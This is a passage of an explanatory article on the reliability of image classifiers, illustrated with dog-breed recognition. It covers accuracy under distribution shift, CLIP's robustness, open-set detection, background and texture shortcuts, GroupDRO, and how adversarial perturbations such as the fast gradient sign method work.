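The three systems lose 9, 15 and 14 points of accuracy, with no obvious pattern. On the probit scale, each system's accuracy is exactly halved, so the three lie on a straight line with a slope of ½.

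Miller and colleagues proved a similar result for pictures described by many measurements. In their model, the gap between the classes changes by a factor *α*, the spread changes by a factor *γ*, and the averages also move in a random direction. The slope is *α*/*γ*. The random movement has little effect because, with many measurements, it is unlikely to align with the combination of measurements a classifier uses.

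The proof also implies that the line should break down under some shifts, such as those that affect some measurements much more than others. Ordinary random noise does this because it changes every pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to small pictures of common objects, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

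Results on some real images also depart from the line. Models that were all about 95 per cent accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals ranged from 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 95 per cent on samples from a new hospital. For wild animals photographed by fixed cameras in new places, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. These photographs are perhaps the closest case to a dog on a home camera, so a breed classifier's benchmark score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on home footage.

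Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relation can even reverse, with more accurate models on ordinary data having lower shifted accuracy, if the training data contain wrong labels and many features unrelated to the class. A model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to those features, which may change in new pictures. Wrong labels do not always have this effect, since ImageNet has many of them and its networks stayed close to the line on ImageNetV2.

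### Why CLIP left the line

CLIP, which matches photographs with sentences, departed most clearly from the line for ImageNet networks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared zero-shot CLIP models with ordinary ImageNet networks on seven sets of natural images. CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75 per cent. For example, if an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent, a 75 per cent reduction would shrink the drop from 20 points to 5.

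CLIP's developers suggested an explanation. A network trained on ImageNet can exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, and a zero-shot model should depend less on them because it has not been trained on that collection. But CLIP also differs from ordinary networks in its use of captions, its loss function and the number and variety of its training pictures, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered.

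*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that this advantage was largely limited to natural images and generally did not extend to artificially altered ones. On ImageNetV2, CLIP had better effective robustness than standard networks but not better relative robustness.

Fang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). In one test, they trained CLIP on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with the text that accompanied them on the web. The resulting models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks, which was evidence against captions or CLIP's loss function as the cause. Training on YFCC, a broad collection of Flickr pictures, made models substantially more robust. The team also ruled out the size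 of the training set, and concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from which pictures it is trained on.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reported the same pattern across more models. Zero-shot CLIP models were robust when trained on any of several large web collections, but not when trained on ImageNet-Captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question.

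If the training pictures are what matters, they could help in two ways. Their variety might teach the network features that work on many kinds of image, or some of the hundreds of millions of web pictures might closely resemble the test pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing the training pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are, then training CLIP again. Its accuracy did not fall significantly, and it remained far more robust than ImageNet networks of similar ordinary accuracy. Close resemblance to individual test pictures therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's robustness.

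In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the same group removed a style of picture instead. They sorted web images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on the same number of mixed pictures, and the gap persisted at every training set size they tried. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions greatly improved accuracy on renditions.

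The two results are compatible. CLIP apparently needs training pictures of the same general kind as the test pictures, but not near copies of them. Its success on drawings is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation, because its training data already included drawings. For dogs, this suggests that a model trained on many home-camera images should do better on pictures from such cameras, even if none of the training images shows the dog in question. However, none of these experiments measured accuracy on breeds.

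*Interpreting CLIP* reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it less robust, although it remains more robust than a network trained on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning CLIP on Stanford Dogs to build a breed classifier could similarly raise its benchmark score but reduce its advantage on other photographs.

These studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how much accuracy the latest vision-language models lose on unfamiliar pictures.

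### New breeds of a familiar animal

A system that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers should also recognise a dalmatian as a dog. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses this example to introduce a set of tests of whether a system can recognise new members of a known category. The system has to learn from its training photographs what all dogs have in common, but it does not have to name the breed.

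Santurkar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "bear", "fruit" or "ball". They then randomly assigned the subclasses in each group to either training or testing. Because all the photographs come from ImageNet, a change of source cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

The groups needed some care, because some categories in WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet, have little to do with appearance. For example, umbrellas and roofs both count as coverings. WordNet's branch for dogs is also 25 times as large as the one for cats. The team removed categories of the first kind and put "dog" on the same level as "cat". They then built four tasks:

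| Task | Broad classes | Subclasses in each |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13, such as mammals and appliances | 20 |
| Entity-30 | 30, such as fruit and carnivores | 8 |
| Living-17 | 17, such as apes and bears | 4 |
| Non-living-26 | 26, such as fences and balls | 4 |

The networks did well on new photographs of the subclasses they had trained on. On subclasses absent from their training, accuracy fell by more than 30 per cent in most cases. More accurate networks lost a smaller share of their accuracy.

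A task like this could be unfair, since a few examples may not make clear what a category includes. The team therefore tested people on a simpler version, showing workers two unnamed groups of training pictures and asking which group each new picture belonged to. The workers were only slightly less accurate on new subclasses than on familiar ones, and on two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than the workers on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones. The workers may have had an advantage, because they had seen bears and fruit before the test, even though the groups had no names.

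Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer on pictures of the new subclasses to find out whether the networks lacked useful features or used them badly. Accuracy rose considerably, so the features already contained much of the information needed. But it was still lower than that of a network trained on the new subclasses from the start, so some useful features were missing.

Other changes to training, such as covering random parts of the pictures or using pictures with computed changes to the pixels, helped less. They raised the share of accuracy the networks kept by no more than a few percentage points. A developer who wants a network to recognise dogs in general would probably do best to include as many breeds as possible in the training set.

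### Breeds with no name on the list

An ordinary breed classifier assigns every dog a breed from its list, even when the dog's actual breed is not on it. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) describes the alternative, open-set recognition, in which a system has to classify images from known classes and detect those from unknown ones.

The simplest method is to reject a photograph when the highest probability is low. This can fail because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the earlier example, a Pembroke corgi had logits of 4.0 for Pembroke, 3.2 for Cardigan and 0 for beagle, which gave probabilities of 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. Suppose a dog of an unlisted breed has logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −3.0. Each is 3 lower, so the probabilities are the same as before, even though the highest logit has fallen from 4.0 to 1.0.

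For this reason, Vaze, Han and colleagues proposed in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) using the highest logit itself as the score. The system outputs "unknown" if that score is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it would identify the Pembroke and reject the other dog.

The choice of threshold involves a trade-off, so researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image from a known class scores higher than a randomly chosen image from an unknown class. If three images of known breeds have top logits of 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5, and two images of unknown breeds have 2.0 and 1.0, the known breed scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Random scores would average 50 per cent.

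Vaze and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. Across several standard tests, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On a small version of ImageNet, they raised the AUROC of a simple baseline from 57.7 to 82.7 per cent just by training the classifier for longer and altering the training pictures in more varied ways. Switching from probabilities to logits added only 0.3 points there, though it helped more on some other datasets.

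The standard tests had a weakness. A network might learn four kinds of vehicle and then have to reject bees and babies, which it could do by reacting to general differences between the pictures. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark from birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet. For birds, a network learns 100 species and has to reject 100 others. Every photograph in the bird collection has labels for 312 attributes, such as the colour of the breast or the shape of the bill, and the team used them to sort the unknown species by their similarity to the known ones. These are some of the results with the highest logit as the score:

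| Collection | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, easier unknown classes | AUROC, harder unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.2% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | not compared here | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 78.7% | 72.8% |

For the harder birds, an unknown species scored higher than a known one in about a fifth of pairs. Similarity mattered much more than the number of unknown classes. On ImageNet, the harder classes lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6. An unlisted dog that closely resembles a listed breed is therefore likely to be a more serious problem than many missing breeds that look quite different.

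Later gains on this benchmark have been modest. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports an AUROC 1 to 2 points higher than Vaze and colleagues' on the bird, car and aircraft collections. *SmoothOperator* still used the same three in 2026.

None of these datasets consists of dogs, and a fair version for dogs would need networks that were not pre-trained on the breeds treated as unknown. Vaze and colleagues pre-trained their bird, car and aircraft networks on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the classes that were supposed to be unknown. Most of the breed classifiers described earlier were pre-trained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned breeds that are missing from their final list.

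## Which cues does the network rely on?

A network can identify a dog's breed from cues outside the dog. If most of the training photographs of one breed show snow, the network can learn to rely on the snow rather than the shape of the ears. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change. Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal this shortcut, because photographs from the same source also tend to show that breed in snow. Researchers therefore alter one part of the picture, such as the background, and check whether the network's answer changes.

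### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose snow appears in 95 per cent of the training photographs of breed A and 5 per cent of those of breed B. A rule that labels every photograph with snow as A and every other photograph as B is right 95 per cent of the time. If snow instead appears in 5 per cent of new photographs of A and 95 per cent of those of B, the same rule is right only 5 per cent of the time.

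A network that uses the dog as well as the snow can still be misled by the background. Suppose the background points to the right breed in 95 per cent of training photographs, three traits such as the ears, muzzle and tail each do so in 80 per cent, and all the cues vary independently within a breed. The most accurate rule for the training data weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for each trait. The rule adds up the weights for each breed and picks the breed with the larger total. The background therefore decides the answer unless all three traits favour the other breed, since two traits weigh about 2.8 and three weigh about 4.2.

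| Rule | Same backgrounds as in training | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Snow alone | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Three traits of the dog, by majority | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Snow and traits, weighted for the training data | 96.8% | 53.6% |

The combined rule is the most accurate on the training data and on any test set from the same source, so ordinary training and testing both favour it. But when the backgrounds change, it is much less accurate than a rule that uses the traits alone.

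Gradient descent can strengthen the shortcut, because the training signal fades as the network's confidence in the correct breed rises. Once snow alone raises that breed's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the gradient on the breed's logit shrinks from −0.5 to −0.05, and the snowy photographs do little to improve the features that respond to ears. Backgrounds may also be easier to learn. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often take up most of the image.

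### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks depend on the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, because too few photographs had boxes around the object for them to keep the original classes.

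Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified about 40 to 50 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about broad classes, although this result does not show that a network uses that information when the object is visible.

The pasted pictures tested that. These are the results for a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet:

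| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

The drop from 96.2 to 82.3 per cent probably comes mostly from flaws in the cutting and pasting. It cannot come from a mismatch between object and background, since both belong to the same class. Only the further drop of 6.0 points measures the effect of a background from the wrong class. A network of the same design trained on just the nine broad classes lost 14.3 points.

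Xiao and colleagues left the smaller loss unexplained. They tested whether it came from ImageNet's larger size or from its many similar classes, including dog breeds, which might force a network to rely on the animal. They found no evidence for either explanation.

Some backgrounds had much larger effects than these averages suggest. For 87.5 per cent of the cut-out objects, the team found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. A single insect background had this effect on 52 per cent of the non-insect objects.

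Training on objects with random backgrounds greatly reduced the network's dependence on the background. It raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background had helped. This trade-off should matter less for breeds, since backgrounds give little information about them. The experiment put all dogs in one class, so it did not measure how much backgrounds affect the choice between two breeds.

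### Dog breeds in generated scenes

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 152,064 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six settings: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain. The team made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, so they could choose how often each breed appeared in each setting. A second program captioned every picture, and the team discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

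Three of the benchmark's six tasks are one-to-one: each breed has its own usual background in training. In the hard version, for example, Labradors usually appear in snow during training, but the test shows dachshunds in snow. An ordinary network's most common error was to call those dachshunds Labradors.

The other tasks are many-to-many, with two breeds sharing two backgrounds. In the hard version, the pairs swap backgrounds between training and testing:

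| Breeds | Training backgrounds | Test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog and dachshund | Beach and snow | Desert and mountain |
| Labrador and corgi | Desert and mountain | Beach and snow |

The background cannot separate a bulldog from a dachshund here, so a network has to learn something about the dogs. But it could still take a shortcut by using the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog to choose the breed within that pair. It would then score 100 per cent in training and 0 per cent on the test.

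Every method Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98 to 99 per cent when the backgrounds matched those in training. When the backgrounds were swapped in the hard many-to-many task, a 50-layer ResNet with ordinary training scored 58.7 per cent, and the best of five methods designed to reduce such errors scored 68.9 per cent. The task labelled "medium" was about as difficult, with a best score of 67.8 per cent.

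Scores have since risen. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, trained one network to name the breed and another to name the background, and penalised the first for using the same regions of the picture as the second. Roder and Schweighofer cut out the dogs and pasted them onto other backgrounds during training. All three studies report average accuracy on the hard many-to-many task for a 50-layer ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet:

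| Study | Ordinary training | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues, 2023 | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Medina and colleagues, 2026 | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Roder and Schweighofer, 2026 | 74.9% | 85.7% |

Results with ordinary training improved by 16.2 points between the first study and the last, and results with the best method improved by 16.8. The best method's advantage hardly changed, so better remedies do not explain most of this rise. The studies probably differed in their starting weights or training settings.

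The averages also obscure poor results on some combinations of breed and background. The method Roder and Schweighofer proposed scored only 64.3 per cent on its worst combination. The highest average they report for this task, 92.8 per cent, came from CLIP, which they used without training it on the benchmark.

### Huskies, wolves and malamutes

The best-known example of a shortcut is a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by detecting snow. Researchers built in this fault on purpose, though the story is often retold as if they discovered it after training the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, and used the classifier to test whether explanations help people notice a problem.

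Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf appeared in snow and no husky did. It was a simple linear classifier that used features from an early layer of a pre-trained Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that had most influenced the prediction.

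| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, although some students might have noticed the snow anyway on a second look at the pictures. The experiment does not show how often networks learn such shortcuts from ordinary image collections, because the researchers had arranged for snow to predict the label perfectly.

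A more direct way to check for a shortcut is to add the suspected cue to a picture and run the network again. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* describes such a test for the network that partly used people's heads to tell Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies. The researchers pasted a person into the corner of 60 photographs that the network had labelled as huskies, to see whether its answers would shift towards malamute. As a control, they put a black patch there instead, which changed the predictions only slightly, so hiding that corner would not by itself explain a large shift.

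### Texture or shape?

A network can also rely on the wrong property of the animal itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and their co-workers (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, using style transfer to repaint one image with the surface patterns of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, a 50-layer ResNet's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9 per cent.

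Geirhos et al. (2019) concluded that ImageNet networks mainly recognise textures, while people mainly recognise shapes. The network's design did not force this result, because the same ResNet learned to use shape when it was trained on a version of ImageNet in which each image's textures were replaced with those of a painting.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify images well without using an object's overall shape. Its BagNet model classifies a picture from the features in small patches and ignores how the patches are arranged. BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6 per cent with patches 33 pixels wide and matched AlexNet with patches 17 pixels wide.

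BagNet's results show that local details are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary network may still use the arrangement of parts, as the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 appears to. BagNet's score is a top-5 accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how well local details distinguish similar breeds.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed the evidence from conflicting cues. They had three objections:

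- **Mixed cues.** The transferred texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "elephant" was not necessarily responding to texture alone.
- **Unequal areas.** The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more influence on a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture.
- **Suggestive buttons.** People chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

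Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. The test had 16 broad categories with 50 photographs each. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network kept:

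| Network | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 6 × 6 shuffle lowered every network's accuracy by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Better training considerably reduced the ResNet's dependence on local shape without changing its design. CLIP came closest to the people in the study, who kept 76.3 per cent of their accuracy under the same shuffle.

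The two experiments can disagree about the same network because the first measures which cue has more influence when two conflict, and the second measures whether the network can still recognise an object when a cue is removed. Suppose a cat's outline adds 3 to the "cat" logit and its fur adds 4, while an elephant's skin adds 4 to the "elephant" logit. If a picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the "elephant" logit is higher, at 4 to 3, which looks like a bias towards texture. If the fur is smoothed away from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the "cat" logit is still higher, at 3 to 0, which suggests that the network does not need texture.

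The newer experiment does not compare shape and texture fairly either. By the team's own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape information in a picture, while the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore arise because the experiment removed more of the shape than of the texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network, but they report similar patterns with other ways of suppressing the cues.

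Texture can be a reasonable cue for identifying a breed. Curly-coated and flat-coated retrievers, for example, are named after their coats. Unlike snow in the background, the coat stays with the dog when the setting changes. But a haircut can make it misleading, so a network that relied on the coat alone would be fragile.

Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88 per cent of them, but the network relied unusually heavily on texture for some classes, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever. This breed has a wavy coat, so the network may have been using a sensible cue. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs, disrupting shape again harmed performance most.

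### Training for the worst group

One remedy for shortcuts is to change what the training procedure minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, divides the training photographs into groups by label and background. In the example with snow, there are four groups: breed A in snow, A without snow, B in snow and B without snow. If group *g* has *n*_g photographs, its average loss is:

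*L*_g(*θ*) = (1/*n*_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *θ* stands for all the network's weights, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on photograph *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs, so a group with few photographs has little influence. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g *L*_g(*θ*)

In the snow example, a network that relies on the background might give the right breed a probability of 0.95 in the common groups but only 0.05 in the rare ones, while a network that relies on the dog might give it a probability of 0.8 in every group.

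| Network | Loss, common groups | Loss, rare groups | Average over photographs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on snow | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Relies on the dog | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Ordinary training selects the network that relies on snow because its average loss is slightly lower, whereas GroupDRO selects the one that relies on the dog.

In practice, switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so the procedure gives each group a weight *q*_g and adjusts the weights gradually:

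*q*_g ← *q*_g exp(*ηL*_g) / Σ_h *q*_h exp(*ηL*_h)

It then takes a gradient step to reduce Σ_g *q*_g*L*_g. The step size *η* controls how quickly the group weights change. Suppose all four group weights start at 0.25, *η* is 0.5 and the network relies on snow. After one update, each rare group has a weight of 0.41 and each common group 0.09. The rare groups supply 5 per cent of the photographs but have 81 per cent of the total weight in the next step.

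The method requires someone to suspect the right shortcut in advance and record it for every training photograph, for example by marking which ones show snow. The training set must also contain photographs that break the pattern. If every photograph of breed A shows snow, the group "breed A without snow" is empty and has no loss to minimise.

Roder and Schweighofer's results show that GroupDRO, a training method that minimises loss on the worst-performing group, can depend heavily on having training pictures that break the usual pairing of bird and background. They tested it on Waterbirds, which consists of water and land birds pasted onto pictures of water and land. Its 4,795 training pictures include only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. With these pictures included, GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9 to 82.2 per cent. Without them, it scored 27.6 per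 cent, below the 33.4 per cent from ordinary training.

The same difference appeared with dogs. In the hard one-to-one task of Spawrious, every breed sometimes appears on a shared background, and GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 71.7 to 80.1 per cent. In the hard many-to-many task, every training picture follows the pattern linking breeds to backgrounds, and GroupDRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 51.3 to 47.1 per cent.

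Swapping backgrounds during training avoids this problem by creating the missing combinations. Roder and Schweighofer marked the bird by hand in 287 pictures and trained a small network to find it in the rest. They then cut out the birds, filled the holes this left, and pasted each bird onto a random background. Even without the two rare groups, accuracy on the worst group reached 92.2 per cent. The method does not need a label for each background, but it works only if the misleading cue is outside the animal. It could break a link between a breed and snow but would not help with an unusual haircut.

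### Do larger pre-trained models still take shortcuts?

Models trained on huge web collections encounter dogs in many settings, which could make any one background less informative. Roder and Schweighofer tested three such models without training them on the benchmarks. They were CLIP, Qwen3-VL and SAM 3, which finds objects that match a text description. The table compares them with an ordinarily trained 50-layer ResNet:

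| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious hard many-to-many, average | Spawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 93.6% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 81.6% | 64.0% |
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 92.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.5% | 70.6% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

All three did better than the ResNet on the dogs but worse on the birds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in web pictures and aren't strongly linked there to the backgrounds used in Spawrious, whereas water birds usually appear near water. Training on a large collection can therefore make a network rely less on one shortcut while it learns another.

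Qwen3-VL's accuracy on Waterbirds dropped considerably without an instruction to ignore the background. This is fairly direct evidence that a large model from 2025 still used the background by default.

The evidence for CLIP is less clear. Its average accuracy of 60.0 per cent on Waterbirds is only 10 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it may also have had trouble with the broad categories "waterbird" and "landbird". On Spawrious, its accuracy on the worst group was about 13 points below its average, but a breed that is hard to recognise could cause such a gap even if the background had no effect.

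## Why can an invisible change to an image alter the answer?

A network's answer can depend on visible cues, such as the snow behind a wolf, but also on patterns too faint for people to notice. A program can therefore change the answer by altering the picture in ways people can't see. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this effect in deep networks. They took a picture **x** that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class *l*, and looked for the smallest change **r** that would produce it:

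minimise ‖**r**‖₂ subject to *f*(**x** + **r**) = *l*, with every value of **x** + **r** between 0 and 1

Here *f* is the classifier and ‖**r**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the team minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for class *l*. They found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. They altered a variety of photographs so that AlexNet classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

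Random noise does far less damage than perturbations designed to cause errors. On pictures of handwritten digits, designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet about half of the network's answers were still right.

Many of the perturbations also transferred, meaning they fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Some fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, so they could not all be accidents of one network's training. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" among the possible pictures, which random noise would rarely hit.

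### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, arguing that even a linear classifier is vulnerable if its input has enough values.

Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes is a weighted sum of the picture's values, **w** · **x**. A perturbation **η** changes the gap by **w** · **η**. If no value may change by more than *ε*, the largest increase comes from moving every value by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign:

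**η** = *ε* sign(**w**), which gives **w** · **η** = *ε* Σᵢ|*w*ᵢ| = *εmn*

where *n* is the number of values and *m* is the average size of the weights. Reversing all the signs reduces the gap by the same amount. Each change stays tiny however many values there are, but their combined effect grows with *n*.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they are scaled to run from 0 to 1, one brightness level is 1/255. Suppose the weights separating two breeds average 0.001 in size. Changing every value by one level can then shift the gap between the breeds' logits by 150,528 × 0.001/255 ≈ 0.59. In the earlier example, the Pembroke corgi's logit was 0.8 above the Cardigan's. Suppose it is also 12 above the logit for a ship, and that the weights separating corgis from ships have the same average size.

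| Change to every value | Shift in the gap | Pembroke's lead over Cardigan | Pembroke's lead over ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 12.00 |
| 1/255 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 11.41 |
| 2/255 | 1.18 | −0.38 | 10.82 |
| 8/255 | 4.72 | −3.92 | 7.28 |
| 21/255 | 12.40 | −11.60 | −0.40 |

A change of two levels is enough to switch the answer from one corgi breed to the other, but switching it to "ship" takes 21 levels. The real figures would be slightly higher, because a value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.

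If the program chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, random noise of one level typically shifts the result by *εm*√*n*, or about 0.0015. That is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the computed perturbation, so a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a faint pattern.

Larger pictures are not always easier to attack. If a classifier spreads the same total weight over four times as many values, *m* falls to a quarter of its value and the shift stays the same.

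A deep network has no single list of weights that connects pixels to breeds. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which backpropagation can compute in one pass:

**η** = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, **x**, *y*))

In this formula, *θ* is the network's weights and *y* is the correct class. Training uses a similar gradient to reduce the loss by adjusting the weights, whereas this formula keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method. The method changed GoogLeNet's answer with an *ε* of 0.007 on the network's input scale, which they equated with the smallest step in an 8-bit picture. On a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, a much larger *ε* of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

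### How real networks differ from the linear case

A linear classifier uses the same weights for every picture, but in a network with ReLUs, the gradient depends on which units are active. A perturbation can switch units on or off. As long as it switches none, the logits are an exactly linear function of the pixels.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but offered a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly near a picture. It found that pictures and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear explanation is therefore incomplete, but the formula can still work because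 a path made of many short straight pieces can go uphill most of the way.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the single-step fast method on Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. A change of two brightness levels halved top-1 accuracy, but raising the limit to 32 levels reduced it little further. In a linear classifier, sixteen times the change would shift every gap sixteen times as far. The network probably behaves differently because the gradient at the original picture becomes a poor guide to larger changes. Taking many steps of one level each, with a new gradient every time, caused more errors with changes that were harder to see.

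Perturbations can also work on printed images. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting. The network still misclassified a large fraction of them, even though the team had not adapted the perturbations for printing.

### Swapping one breed for another

An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular one. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) gives an example of a targeted attack in which an imperceptible change to an image switched the answer from golden retriever to cabbage butterfly.

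When classes look alike, an untargeted attack tends to push the image into the nearest one. In the corgi example, the network gives the Cardigan a much higher probability than the beagle, so the Cardigan's logit has about 25 times as much influence on the direction of the attack. The Cardigan also has the smallest gap to overcome.

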